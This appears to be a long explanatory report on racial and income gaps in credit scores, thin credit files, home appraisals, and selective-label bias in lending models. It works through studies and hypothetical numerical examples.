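Bakker and colleagues found that credit scores understate Black borrowers' risk, even though the many on-time payments missing from credit files might be expected to make scores exaggerate it. They tested calibration, which means that people with the same score default at the same rate whichever group they belong to. They took people's scores in 2016 and checked who became at least 90 days late on any account by 2020. Among those who started with a score of 650, 61 percent of Black people fell that far behind, compared with 52 percent of Hispanic people, 47 percent of white people and 39 percent of Asian people.

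A Black borrower with a score of 650 was about 30 percent more likely to fall seriously behind on payments than a white borrower with the same score. The law forbids scoring companies from using race as a predictor, but the researchers estimate that doing so would widen the average gap between Black and white scores from 100 to about 130 points.

These delinquency rates are high because they cover four years and every kind of account, including phone bills. They don't measure the chance that a borrower with a score of 650 will default on a new mortgage, since someone might let a phone bill go to collections but keep paying her mortgage. Bakker and colleagues note that Blattner and Nelson (2024) found no such miscalibration among mortgage applicants, so the result for the whole population may not apply to every lending decision.

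The gap in missed payments between Black and white people with the same credit score was largest among the young. At age 25, Black people were on average 23 percent more likely to fall behind. The gap narrowed by age 30, as credit files recorded more payments, and then stayed about the same. One possible cause is noise in the scores of people with short credit histories.

VantageScore's own 2022 study found almost no difference in calibration by race. The study used the racial makeup of ZIP codes in place of each person's race, which mixes the groups together. When Bakker and colleagues used ZIP codes the same way, they also found almost no difference. They concluded that the ZIP code method was the main reason for the company's result.

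The second test groups people by how they later repaid and compares their earlier credit scores. Among those with no serious delinquency from 2016 to 2020, Black people's scores in 2016 averaged 75 points lower than white people's. Lenders therefore saw much lower scores, on average, for Black people who went on to repay as well, by this measure, as white people.

Both results can be true at once. In this hypothetical example, each group has 1,000 people and only two scores are possible:

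| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a score of 650 | 700 | 300 |
| Of these, people who pay on time | 280 (40%) | 150 (50%) |
| People with a score of 750 | 300 | 700 |
| Of these, people who pay on time | 240 (80%) | 630 (90%) |
| Average score of everyone who pays on time | 696 | 731 |

At either score, people in group A are less likely to pay on time than people in group B, so the score is too generous to group A as a whole. But a larger share of group A starts with a score of 650, including many people who will pay. As a result, group A's reliable payers score an average of 35 points lower than group B's. A lender that required a score of 700 would refuse 54 percent of the people in group A who would have paid and 19 percent of those in group B.

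Changing the score to fix one of these problems would tend to worsen the other. To equalize delinquency rates at each score, a company would have to lower group A's scores further, including those of its reliable payers. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved mathematically that when groups have different delinquency rates, only a score that predicts perfectly can pass both tests. The Minneapolis Fed article *Why do some people pay loans on time?* (Horwich, 2026) describes this result.

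Past missed payments only partly explain why some reliable payers have low credit scores. Horwich reports that among 25-year-olds with no delinquencies before or after they were scored, Black people's scores were on average more than 30 points lower than white people's. Other information in the credit file, such as the age of a person's accounts or how much of their credit limit they use, must account for that difference. By middle age, the gap among people with no delinquencies had shrunk by more than half.

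The calibration test also relies on the credit file to measure who fell behind. Suppose two customers each leave a $150 phone bill unpaid, and the company sends only one of the debts to a collector. The file would show only one of the two delinquencies. If companies pursued Black customers' debts more often, this would appear in the data as a difference in repayment. Bakker and colleagues' test could not detect this, and their paper does not show that it happens.

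### How old sale prices enter new valuations

When appraisers value a house from recent sales nearby, they adjust for differences between the houses. If a similar house without a second bathroom sold for $215,000, and a second bathroom is worth $10,000, that sale suggests a value of $225,000 for a house that has one. An automated valuation model estimates values statistically from a much larger set of sales and property records. Both methods treat past prices as evidence of what a house is worth, and neither requires anyone to know the owner's race.

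The hypothetical Chicago buyer described earlier agreed to pay $240,000 with $24,000 down. If the house appraises at $225,000, her lender will base the loan on that lower figure and lend 90 percent of it, or $202,500, instead of $216,000. She would then need $37,500 in cash, $13,500 more than she planned. She can find the money, walk away, or ask the seller to accept $225,000. If the seller agrees, that price goes into the public records, and the next appraiser on the block may use it as a comparison.

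Lending discrimination can affect home valuations long after the discrimination ends. When lenders return to a neighborhood they avoided, the first valuations are still based on sales from when scarce credit held prices down.

Low valuations can slow a recovery in prices, but they cannot prevent one if enough buyers can cover the difference between the valuation and the price. A cash buyer could pay the full $240,000 for the Chicago house, and that price would then support higher valuations nearby. By 2010, the gap in house values across HOLC's old boundary between the two lowest grades had nearly closed.

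### Whether appraisers undervalue homes in Black neighborhoods

One way to look for undervaluation is to compare a home's appraisal with the contract price, which is the price the buyer and seller agreed on. The 2025 paper *Machine Learning Fairness in House Price Prediction* cites a report in which appraisals fell below the contract price in 12.5 percent of cases in Black communities, about 15 percent in Hispanic communities and 7.4 percent in white communities.

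Goldstein and Squires (2026), in *Mortgage lending transparency matters more than ever*, find the same pattern in FHFA's national figures. Appraisals were below the sale price more often in minority neighborhoods and above it more often in white ones. They argue that honest errors should be small and random, so only racial or ethnic bias can explain the difference.

Their argument rules out one explanation other than bias, that houses in minority neighborhoods are simply harder to value. If they were, appraisers there would make more errors in both directions, and high appraisals would be more common there too. Other explanations remain possible. Buyers short of cash sometimes ask the seller to pay their closing costs and raise the price to match. A $200,000 house might then have a contract price of $206,000, and an appraiser who valued it at $200,000 would be right. If such deals are more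 common in minority neighborhoods, low appraisals will be too. To isolate bias, researchers would need to compare similar houses with similar contracts.

Goldstein and Squires also point out that both kinds of mismatch fell sharply around 2020 and 2021, as public attention to appraisal bias grew. The Biden administration set up a task force on appraisal bias, PAVE, in June 2021. Appraisers may have become more careful, but the pandemic housing boom also changed prices and buyers' behavior in those years. The Department of Housing and Urban Development disbanded PAVE in 2025, but FHFA has published no annual figures for the years after 2023 that could show whether the gap returned when scrutiny eased.

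Comparing appraisals with contract prices also misses any discrimination that lowered the contract price, because an appraisal that matches a depressed price counts as accurate. For this reason, *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a paper on property tax assessments, treats sale prices as a potentially biased guide to market value. It describes homes in majority-Black neighborhoods as systematically devalued.

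Researchers measure that devaluation by comparing similar houses in different neighborhoods, but they can disagree about what "similar" should cover. Suppose identical houses sell for $200,000 in a Black neighborhood and $250,000 in a white one, and adjusting for residents' incomes, schools and shops leaves only $10,000 of the difference unexplained. One researcher could attribute that $10,000 to race and the rest to the neighborhood. Another could reply that past discrimination helped shape the incomes, schools and shops, so the adjustment removes part of what she wants to measure. The $10,000 figure is closer to the effect of buyers' or appraisers' present attitudes, while the full $50,000 also includes the effects of past discrimination and of causes unrelated to discrimination.

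Individual complaints can provide evidence that neighborhood averages cannot, such as two appraisals of the same house. Few outsiders can weigh that evidence until a court has examined it. The Justice Department's case involving Rocket and a Black homeowner, which began under the Biden administration, was still unresolved in August 2026. Andrew Martinez (2026) reports in *DOJ, Rocket ready to talk settlement in appraisal bias case* that both sides were then willing to discuss a settlement.

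### Errors in automated valuations

An automated valuation model can reproduce home prices lowered by discrimination, even without the personal contact that might lead a prejudiced appraiser to react to a homeowner's race. Developers typically train and test these models by comparing their estimates with actual sale prices. If discrimination has lowered prices in a neighborhood by 10 percent, a model that predicts those lower prices exactly will appear accurate.

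Models can also be less accurate in some neighborhoods than in others. *Measuring Racial Disparities in Rent Growth Under Algorithmic Landlord Concentration* (2026) cites a 2020 Urban Institute study of model accuracy as evidence that the models systematically undervalue homes in majority-Black neighborhoods. But a difference in accuracy does not by itself show undervaluation, because an inaccurate model can also overvalue homes. Percentage errors can also be larger where houses are cheap, since an error of $15,000 is 15 percent of the value of a $100,000 house but only 5 percent of the value of a $300,000 one.

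Valuation errors that cancel out on average can still harm buyers. Suppose ten houses each sell for $100,000, and a model values five at $85,000 and five at $115,000. The average estimate is right, but the five buyers with low valuations may have to find more cash or lose their loans. The other five gain little, because the lender still bases the loan on the lower purchase price.

### Current rules on valuations

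Six federal agencies adopted a rule on automated valuation models in 2024, and it took effect on October 1, 2025, according to FHFA's *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024). Lenders that use the models in transactions covered by the rule must have policies and controls designed to:

- ensure a high level of confidence in the estimates;
- protect against the manipulation of data;
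- avoid conflicts of interest;
- test and review random samples;
- comply with nondiscrimination laws.

Congress specified the first four standards and let the agencies add others, as the FDIC explains in its copy of the rule. The agencies added the standard on discrimination but gave no new guidance on how to meet it, according to NAR's *Final Rule on Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models*. A lender that checks its model only against sale prices could find large errors but would not notice that the prices themselves were depressed.

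NAR, the realtors' association, had also asked that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac show borrowers any valuation they use to waive an appraisal. The agencies replied that this was outside the rule's scope. Such valuations may become more important because a March 2026 executive order promoted alternatives to traditional appraisals, according to Appraisal Buzz's *Friday’s Executive Order and the ROAD to Housing Act* (2026).

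Congress addressed appraisals again in the 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act, which became law on July 11, 2026. The act requires federal housing agencies to maintain procedures for borrowers with federally backed mortgages to request a reconsideration of value or another appraisal. It guarantees neither a second appraisal nor a higher value, according to The Close's *21st Century ROAD to Housing Act Becomes Law*. A borrower can use the procedure to report a bathroom the appraiser missed or suggest a more comparable sale. It helps less when the appraiser described the house correctly and nearby houses did sell for low prices.

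The act also gives the Government Accountability Office 240 days, until early March 2027, to study whether a public database of appraisals is feasible. The study will cover data from automated models held by federal agencies and by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, according to Class Valuation's *What the 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act means for appraisers*. It must also consider costs and borrowers' privacy, according to the Appraisal Institute's *Appraisal Provisions Included in the 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act* (2026). With records of individual valuations, researchers could compare similar houses and contracts instead of neighborhood averages, but the act requires only the study.

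## Why sparse credit files make predictions less accurate

A credit file can be correct in every entry, and not overrepresent missed payments, but still contain too little information to predict risk well. Scores computed from sparse files contain more random error, or noise. This noise makes them less precise without raising or lowering them on average. For example, two people with one credit card each might both score 650 even though one is far more likely to default.

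People often attribute poor predictions about minority borrowers to "underrepresentation" in the data. This can mean that the training data include too few people from a group, or that they contain too little information about each person. Adding similar records for more people would help only with the first problem.

### Few people versus thin files

Kumar and colleagues give an example from outside lending of data with too few people from some groups. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that popular photo sets for testing face-analysis software showed mostly white men, and that many commercial programs made a disproportionate number of mistakes on darker-skinned women.

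The error caused by having too few people in the data shrinks as more are added. Suppose 10 percent of people with a certain kind of credit file default. An estimate of that rate from *n* files will typically be off by about √(0.1 × 0.9 / *n*). The error is 3 percentage points with 100 files, 0.3 points with 10,000 and 0.03 points with a million.

If each of the million files instead shows a single credit card, opened six months ago and never paid late, the model must give all of these people the same score because their files look the same. The developer knows almost exactly how many of them will default, but not which ones. Another million files like these would not help, but data on older accounts or rent payments might.

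A small group can also lose out if the same entry means something different for its members. Kumar and colleagues repeat a hypothetical example from car insurance, in which reckless drivers tend to choose red cars, but Asian drivers choose red because they consider it lucky. A simple model trained mostly on other drivers would overestimate the risk of Asian drivers in red cars. The insurer could correct this error with a separate model for Asian drivers, or reduce it by giving their data more weight in training.

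### How much less accurate the scores are

In *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), Blattner and Nelson tested these explanations on about 50 million TransUnion credit files from 2009 to 2017. They estimated people's race and ethnicity from names and addresses, and counted the 25% of applicants with the lowest estimated incomes as low-income. They treated a mortgage lender's check of someone's file as an application. If no new mortgage appeared within the next three quarters, they assumed that the lender had refused the application, although some of these applicants may have changed their minds.

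The researchers judged whether refused applicants would have repaid by looking at their other loans. They counted an applicant as a defaulter if she fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home equity line within 24 months of applying. The paper's figures show a looser match between repayment of such loans and repayment of mortgages than the very close correlation described by Stanford Graduate School of Business. Among approved borrowers, 42 percent of those who defaulted on another loan also fell behind on their mortgage, and borrowers who did both made up only 35 percent of everyone who fell behind on a mortgage. The study is therefore better evidence about debts in general than about mortgages.

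Blattner and Nelson measured accuracy mainly by AUC, the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. VantageScore 3.0 had an AUC of 0.863 for non-minority applicants and 0.805 for minority applicants, a 7 percent drop. Its AUC was 0.868 for higher-income applicants and 0.787 for low-income applicants, a 9 percent drop.

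The racial gap was only 3 percent when the researchers used the race that borrowers had reported to lenders under HMDA. This check covered only approved borrowers, among whom the gap tends to be smaller, so it does not show how large the gap is among all applicants.

A score can also have a lower AUC for one group without being noisier, if that group's members have more similar true risks and are therefore harder to rank.

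### Why retraining the model barely helped

A developer could fix the problem by changing how the model learns if the cause were a shortage of minority borrowers in the data, or entries that meant different things for different groups. Blattner and Nelson built their own models to test whether either was the cause. They used data on 364,979 mortgage applicants, of whom 22.9 percent, or about 84,000, belonged to minority groups. The table gives the AUC for their most accurate method, XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The gaps are the ones they reported, so some differ slightly from gaps calculated from the rounded figures.

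| Training method | Non-minority | Minority | Racial gap | Income gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 0.887 | 0.840 | 0.047 | 0.077 |
| A separate model for each group | 0.887 | 0.839 | 0.048 | 0.074 |
| Separate models trained on equal numbers of people | 0.884 | 0.839 | 0.046 | 0.075 |
| One model, with the groups weighted equally | 0.886 | 0.840 | 0.046 | 0.076 |

None of these changes made much difference. The third row is the clearest test of group size. Cutting the non-minority training sample to the size of the minority one lowered that group's AUC only from 0.887 to 0.884. A model trained on 84,000 people therefore gains little from additional people. A small lender that trains a model on a few hundred minority borrowers could still have too few.

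The separate models also used similar information in similar ways, so a missed payment or a high balance seems to mean much the same thing in each group. Kumar and colleagues point out that a lender could not lawfully use a separate model for each race in any case.

### What the files contain

The contents of the files mattered more. VantageScore's AUC was 0.72 for applicants with one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts. Bakker and colleagues cite a 2024 version of the study for the finding that, with thin files, reliable minority borrowers get grouped with riskier ones.

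To measure the effect, Blattner and Nelson sorted applicants into nine types by whether they had a thin file, a thick file without a mortgage or a thick file with one, and by whether they had no past default, a mild one or a severe one. They called a file thin if it had fewer than nine accounts or less than ten years of history. Differences between groups in the mix of file types explained 46 percent of the racial gap in AUC and 53 percent of the income gap. These shares are approximate because a group's AUC is not a simple average of the AUCs of its subgroups.

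Attributing this half of the gap to thin files alone would be misleading. About 43 percent of minority applicants had thin files, compared with 30 percent of other applicants. But about 53 percent of minority applicants had at some point been at least 90 days late on a debt, compared with 32 percent of others. Thin files with no past default were about equally common in the two groups, at 14 and 15 percent. Bakker and colleagues likewise found a large racial difference in late payments at age 30 but almost none in the number of accounts.

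Past defaults make prediction harder because people default for different reasons. One person may have missed payments during a few months without work and then recovered, while another with a similar file is still unable to pay. The AUC was 0.72 for applicants with a severe past default and 0.82 for those with none.

Even 0.72 may overstate the score's accuracy. In *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores*, Duarte and Fonseca (2026) found that one additional counted credit inquiry lowered people's scores by five points on average. Among people with earlier negative marks, it also raised the default rate by 3.2 percentage points over two years. They estimate that at least 13 percent of the relationship between scores and default in this group is self-fulfilling. A low score can thus help cause the default it predicts, and this effect counts as accuracy in a measure such as AUC.

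The other half of the gap remained when Blattner and Nelson compared similar files, and it was largest among people with no past default. Among applicants with thin files and no past default, the AUC was 0.827 for non-minority applicants and 0.752 for minority applicants. Adding records of payday loans did not narrow the gap. The researchers suspect that less stable incomes make a first default harder to foresee. If a borrower defaults because her employer suddenly closes, lenders could not have predicted it from her past payments. The researchers found some evidence consistent with this explanation but did not test it directly, and they could not rule out that other data, such as bank account records, would help.

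Sparse files can also perpetuate themselves. If a lender refuses someone because her file contains too little information, she gets no loan to repay, and her file still contains too little when she next applies. Blattner and Nelson call this "credit score hysteresis". Blattner told Stanford that the data are "flawed for all sorts of historical reasons", but the study does not trace the sparse files back to redlining.

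### The dispute over better algorithms

Blattner and Nelson conclude that more advanced prediction methods cannot fix the problem. Albanesi and Vamossy (2024) disagree in *Credit Scores: Performance and Equity*. They combined a neural network with a method based on decision trees and trained the combined model on Experian data from a panel of one million households. They then compared its AUC with that of a widely used credit score.

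| Group | Credit score | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Minority | 0.802 | 0.881 |
| Non-minority | 0.864 | 0.910 |
| Gap | 0.062 | 0.029 |
| Lowest-income fifth | 0.735 | 0.855 |
| Everyone else | 0.867 | 0.908 |
| Gap | 0.132 | 0.053 |

The new model used only information from credit files, yet it cut both gaps by more than half. Thin files also reduced its accuracy less than they reduced the credit score's. If minority borrowers had the same mix of thin and thick files as everyone else, the AUC for them would rise by 0.019 with the credit score but by only 0.004 with the new model.

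Blattner and Nelson's machine learning model was more accurate than VantageScore by about 0.06 for both groups, but the racial gap shrank only from 0.055 to 0.047.

The findings may conflict because Blattner and Nelson studied mortgage applicants, while Albanesi and Vamossy studied people with credit files in general, including many who would never apply for a mortgage. The two teams also measured race differently. Albanesi and Vamossy counted people as minority if they lived in a ZIP code where most residents were Black or Hispanic, which misclassifies many individuals. Running both models on the same applicants, with the same measure of race, would show how much these differences matter.

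A more accurate model does not necessarily rank minority borrowers higher. In Albanesi and Vamossy's full sample, people in minority ZIP codes rose about 1 percentile relative to others under the new model. But among mortgage borrowers whose race the researchers knew from HMDA data, Black and Hispanic borrowers fell about 1 percentile.

Albanesi and Vamossy also suspect that conventional scores penalize short credit histories too heavily. Length of credit history accounts for about 15 percent of the variation in credit scores but only 8 percent of the variation in their model's rankings. Unlike noise, an excessive penalty would consistently lower the scores of people with short histories. A scoring company could reduce it without collecting new data.

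### When noise lowers approvals

Noise does not always make a refusal more likely. Suppose applicants' true quality, meaning how likely they are to repay, has an average of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1 in both groups A and B. The score equals true quality plus noise that averages 0, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in group A and 1.1 in group B.

A very high score in group B is more likely to be partly luck, so a careful lender moves its estimate of the applicant back toward the group's average. The best estimate keeps this fraction of the score:

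*w* = 1² / (1² + noise²)

For group A, *w* = 1/1.25, or 0.8. For group B, *w* = 1/2.21, or about 0.45. An applicant with a score of 1 therefore gets an estimate of 0.8 in group A and about 0.45 in group B.

These estimates have a standard deviation of √*w*, which is 0.89 in group A and 0.67 in group B. If quality and noise follow a bell curve, each group's approval rate is the share of a standard bell curve that lies above *b*/√*w*, where *b* is the lender's bar. The table gives approval rates for a strict lender, with a bar at +0.5, and a lenient one, with a bar at −1.

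| | Bar at +0.5 | Bar at −1 |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 31% | 84% |
| Group A | 29% | 87% |
| Group B | 23% | 93% |
| Group B, if the lender wrongly keeps 80% of the score | 34% | 80% |

Noise makes it harder for applicants in group B to stand out from the average, which the strict lender requires. It also makes it easier for them to avoid looking much worse than average, which is all the lenient lender requires. When a lender correctly accounts for noise, the noise lowers a group's approvals only if the approval threshold is above the group's average.

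Noise causes more mistakes whether the lender is strict or lenient. The strict lender refuses 49 percent of the people in group B whose true quality is above its bar, compared with 24 percent in group A. The lenient lender approves 72 percent of the people in group B whose true quality is below its bar, compared with 36 percent in group A. Many of those extra loans will end in default, which hurts the borrowers as well as the lender.

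The last row of the table shows what happens if the lender treats both groups' scores as equally reliable. Noise then has the opposite effect, raising group B's approvals at the strict lender and lowering them at the lenient one. Actual scoring models probably fall between these two cases. They cannot use race, but they can learn to move estimates closer to the average for applicants with short credit histories.

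### What equal precision would do for mortgage applicants

Blattner and Nelson applied the same reasoning to the US mortgage market. In their model, a lender combines an applicant's credit score with everything else it knows, such as her debts and down payment, and gives more weight to the less noisy information.

To estimate how well lenders judge risk, the researchers used the timing of bank examinations under the Community Reinvestment Act. Banks lend more freely shortly before an examination, so the additional loans show the default rate among borrowers who barely qualify. These borrowers should default much more often than the average borrower if lenders judge risk well, and at a similar rate if lenders are mostly guessing.

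The researchers estimated that the noise in credit scores had a standard deviation 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others, the same ratio as in the example above. They then calculated what would happen if scores were as precise for disadvantaged applicants as for everyone else.

| | Approval rate now | With equal precision |
|---|---|---|
| Minority applicants | 37.4% | 45.4% |
| Non-minority applicants | 54.5% | 54.5% |
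| Gap | 17.1 points | 9.1 points |
| Low-income applicants | 35.7% | 36.5% |
| Higher-income applicants | 53.5% | 53.5% |
| Gap | 17.8 points | 17.0 points |

Equal precision nearly halved the gap for minority applicants but hardly changed it for low-income applicants, although the paper's abstract describes a reduction of about half for disadvantaged groups. The noise in low-income applicants' scores was only about 1.2 times that in higher-income applicants' scores. Low-income applicants also varied much less in true risk, which helps explain why their AUC was so low. The estimates for this group are less reliable because the examinations had a weaker measured effect on lending to them.

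Even the gain for minority applicants depends mostly on how lenders respond. In the model, competition leaves lenders with no profit, so they lower their cutoff when better scores help them avoid bad loans. The formula above gives a rough idea of what would happen if lenders got better scores but kept their old cutoff. With the researchers' estimates for minority applicants, equal precision raises the fraction of the score that a lender should keep from 87 to 97 percent. If the score were the lender's only information, approvals would rise only from 37.4 to about 38.1 percent.

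Information from outside the credit file already makes up for some of the noise. When Blattner and Nelson removed it from the model, the rate of mistaken refusals rose from 9.7 to 14.0 percent for minority applicants and from 6.2 to 12.6 percent for low-income applicants. Minority applicants' overall approval rate did not change, so a comparison of approval rates would not have shown the harm.

### How noise alone can cause miscalibration

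Noise can also explain why people with the same score default at different rates in different groups, as Bakker and colleagues found. Suppose that groups C and D both have noise of 1.1, but that average quality is 0 in group C and −1 in group D. Consider people with a score of 0. In group C, that score is average, so the best estimate of their quality is 0. In group D, it is one point above average, and the best estimate keeps only 45 percent of that point:

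−1 + 0.45 × 1 = −0.55

People in group D are therefore less likely to repay than people in group C with the same score, even though noise is as likely to lower any person's score as to raise it. A score of 0 is unusually high for group D, so more of the people who reach it did so by luck. If a quality of 0 means a 20 percent risk of default, and each additional point of quality doubles the odds of repayment, the risk at this score is about 20 percent in group C and 27 percent in group D.

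The difference in quality at a given score is (1 − *w*) times the difference between the groups' averages. Reducing the noise from 1.1 to 0.5 would shrink the difference in quality from 0.55 to 0.2, and removing the noise would eliminate it.

If two groups are equally creditworthy on average but one has noisier credit scores, its high scorers will repay less often than people with the same scores in the other group, and its low scorers will repay more often. A given difference in scores therefore corresponds to a smaller difference in risk within the group with noisier scores. Blattner and Nelson found this pattern among mortgage applicants. A credit score 100 points higher was associated with odds of default about 4.5 times lower for non-minority applicants, but only about 2.7 times lower for minority applicants.

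When scores were simulated with noise but no systematic error, groups had different default rates at the same score, much as real applicants did. Noise could therefore produce the pattern, but the simulation doesn't show that it does among real applicants. A score could also be miscalibrated because it leaves out something that predicts default and is more common in one group.

The extent of miscalibration among mortgage applicants is unclear. Blattner and Nelson's 2021 paper reports different default rates at the same credit score, but Bakker and colleagues cite the 2024 version as finding no calibration bias. Blattner and Nelson may have changed their analysis or defined bias more narrowly in the later version.

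Short credit histories probably explain only part of the miscalibration in the population as a whole. Bakker and colleagues found that scores understate racial differences in delinquency most among people in their early to mid-twenties, which fits the noise explanation. But the scores never fully predict those differences, even after people build longer histories.

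## What a model learns when only approved borrowers are observed

A lender that refuses an applicant never finds out whether she would have repaid. Its training data therefore show repayment outcomes only for approved applicants, a problem called selective labels. Blattner and Nelson filled this gap by checking how refused applicants handled their other debts, which a lender's own records don't cover.

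A lender can learn how refused applicants would have performed by approving some people at random. Monedo, a financial technology company that made small loans in Spain, did this with 1,967 applications. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, analyzed the results; three of the researchers worked for Monedo at the time. Among borrowers whom Monedo had approved in the usual way, 39 percent fell at least three months behind. Among those it approved at random, 66 percent did. Monedo had historically approved 20 to 40 percent of applicants. If the true figure was 30 percent, the default rate among the people it refused would have been about

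(66 − 0.3 × 39) ÷ 0.7 ≈ 78 percent.

Most of Monedo's refusals were therefore correct, but about a fifth of the people it refused would have repaid.

Suppose a lender approves a quarter of the applicants with a certain kind of credit file, and 10 percent of those approved default. The default rate for all these applicants could be anywhere from 2.5 percent, if everyone refused would have repaid, to 77.5 percent, if everyone refused would have defaulted. Data on more loans approved by the same criteria would not narrow this range, because it would not show whether the refused applicants would have repaid.

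Narrowing the range requires an assumption about the refused applicants. In *Hidden Tails*, Mansouri (2026) proposes a limit on how far their odds of default can differ from those of approved applicants with the same recorded characteristics. If their odds are at least half and at most twice as high, between 5.3 and 18.2 percent of the refused applicants would have defaulted, and the overall default rate is between 6.4 and 16.1 percent. The lender's data cannot show whether this limit is right.

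The missing outcomes do less harm if the lender based its decisions only on recorded characteristics and approved some applicants with every combination of those characteristics. Refused applicants, if given loans, should then default at the same rate as approved applicants with the same record. The first condition fails if loan officers also relied on unrecorded information, such as their impression from an interview. A lender with a strict cutoff can meet the first condition but not the second, because it approves no one below the cutoff.

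### Reject inference

Many lenders estimate how refused applicants would have performed and use the estimates in training, a practice called reject inference. Ribeiro and Raimundo (2025) point out in *Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion* that traditional methods often assume developers can extrapolate from accepted applicants to rejected ones. Kozodoi and colleagues trained models with several methods and tested them on Monedo's randomly approved loans. The last column of the table gives the default rate if the lender approved the 20 to 40 percent of applicants whom the model rated safest.

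| Method | Main assumption | AUC | Default rate among approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore refused applicants | Approved borrowers are informative enough | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Count every refused applicant as a defaulter | None would have repaid | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Label refused applicants with a model trained on approved ones | The model works equally well for both | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Do the same by score range, but assume more defaults (parceling) | The developer can guess how much riskier refused applicants are | 0.804 | 24.0% |
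| Give more weight to approved borrowers who resemble refused applicants | People with the same record repay alike | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Model approval and repayment together (Heckman model) | Unrecorded influences on the two follow a specified pattern | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Label only selected refused applicants (the researchers' own method) | Confident predictions are reliable for applicants not too unlike approved ones | 0.817 | 22.1% |

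Most of the reject inference methods did about as well as ignoring refused applicants. The researchers' own method lowered the default rate by 1.8 percentage points. They conclude that reject inference has only modest potential to improve a scoring model.

The missing outcomes were a bigger problem for testing. When the researchers tested a model only on approved borrowers, their estimate of its AUC was typically off by about 0.12, far more than the difference between most of the methods. A lender that compares methods only on its approved borrowers could easily choose the wrong one.

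These results come from one lender that refused most applicants. In the researchers' simulations, the missing outcomes did less damage as the approval rate rose, so mortgage lenders may have a smaller problem. Tenev (2024), in *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions*, studied about 2.07 million applications for conventional home-purchase loans from 2018, of which lenders had denied only 6.5 percent. But that figure excludes people who expected a refusal and never applied.

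Another way to correct for refusals is to find a "shadow variable". This is a characteristic that helps predict repayment but had no separate influence on approval, after accounting for repayment and the applicant's other characteristics. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, reexamined data on 9,780 applications to a German bank, which had accepted 4,000 of them, and found no usable shadow variable. Such variables are generally hard to find because a lender will use any recorded characteristic that helps predict repayment, and that characteristic then influences approval.

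Little research has examined how reject inference affects differences between groups. The conference abstract *Reject Inference* (2025) warns that the methods might amplify unfair bias if lenders disproportionately rejected people from protected groups. The Monedo results don't show whether this happens, because Kozodoi and colleagues compared accuracy and profit, not outcomes by race.

### How biased approvals can favor the group they harmed

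*Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) shows that a model trained on biased approvals can be biased in the opposite direction, though many people assume it will be biased in the same direction.

Suppose groups A and B each have 100 applicants whose credit files look the same. In each group, 50 people have steady jobs and a 10 percent risk of default, while the other 50 have a 30 percent risk. The files do not show who has a steady job, but the loan officer asks. The officer is prejudiced and approves everyone in group A but only the 50 people with steady jobs in group B.

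In the lender's data, 20 of the 100 borrowers in group A defaulted (20 percent), compared with 5 of the 50 in group B (10 percent). A model that can distinguish the groups will therefore predict a 20 percent risk for group A and 10 percent for group B, although the true risk is 20 percent in both. With a cutoff of 15 percent, it would approve everyone in group B and refuse everyone in group A.

For any kind of credit file, the model's prediction for a group can be written as

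predicted repayment = true average repayment + average hidden advantage of those approved.

The hidden advantage is whatever the loan officer knew that made the approved applicants safer than their files suggest. If the lender raises the bar for one group, the people who still clear it have a larger hidden advantage on average. Rambachan and Roth prove that a higher bar for a group can only raise or leave unchanged the model's predictions of its members' repayment. They call this "bias reversal". It requires three things:

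- The data show repayment only for approved applicants.
- The lender holds one group to a higher standard.
- The lender uses information that the model does not have.

Loan officers need not judge risk perfectly. The result also holds if they make random errors, under some conditions on how the errors vary.

The theorem compares the model with one trained on a less biased lender's decisions. The model may still refuse more people from group B than from group A if, for instance, group B's files contain more late payments.

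The reversal can also hurt the people it seems to favor. If the lender approves all 100 people in group B because it expects 10 defaults, 20 people will default, and those defaults will go on their credit files.

The example also assumes the model can tell the groups apart, but US law bars credit scoring systems from using race. A model that ignores group membership would combine the 150 approved borrowers, of whom 25 defaulted, and predict a risk of 16.7 percent for everyone. That estimate is too low, but it gives neither group an advantage over the other.

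Other information can restore the advantage if it indicates group membership. Suppose 90 percent of group A live in the north of a city, 90 percent of group B live in the south, and steady jobs are equally common in both places. The default rate among approved borrowers would be 19.5 percent in the north and 11.8 percent in the south. A model that used location would predict an average default risk of 18.7 percent for group A and 12.6 percent for group B.

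The opposite effect is also possible. Suppose instead that everyone in group A lives in the north, along with the 50 people in group B who lack steady jobs, while the rest of group B lives in the south. If the lender approved everyone, the default rate in the north would be 23.3 percent. Refusing the 50 people in group B lowers the observed rate to 20 percent. Everyone in group A benefits from the lower prediction, but only half of group B does.

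### Where the reversal fails

The result depends on what the developer trains the model to predict. The table uses the same 200 applicants and a model that can tell the groups apart.

| What the model predicts | Group A | Group B | Group with the better prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment, using approved borrowers only | 80% | 90% | B |
| Whether the past lender approved the applicant | 100% | 50% | A |
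| Whether the applicant was approved and then repaid | 80% | 45% | A |

Rambachan and Roth prove that in the second and third cases, more bias in past decisions makes the model less favorable to the group that suffered it. In the second case, the model imitates past approvals, as Earnest's allegedly did. In the third, it treats every refused applicant as a defaulter, which was the least accurate method in Monedo's test.

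Tenev used the 2018 mortgage applications to test whether a model would copy lenders' bias. He altered the lenders' decisions to simulate bias against Hispanic applicants, then trained a model on the altered decisions without telling it anyone's ethnicity. The model reproduced the bias because other information in the applications was related closely enough to ethnicity to substitute for it. Since the bias was artificial, the experiment shows how a model can copy discrimination but not how much discrimination the original decisions contained.

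The reversal also happens only if the lender approved some applicants of every kind. If the lender had refused everyone in group B, the data would contain no group B borrowers whose good repayment could help other applicants in the group. Such gaps can be large. Mansouri reports that 46 percent of applications to the online lender LendingClub in 2012 came from people with scores below 660, and that none of them got a loan.

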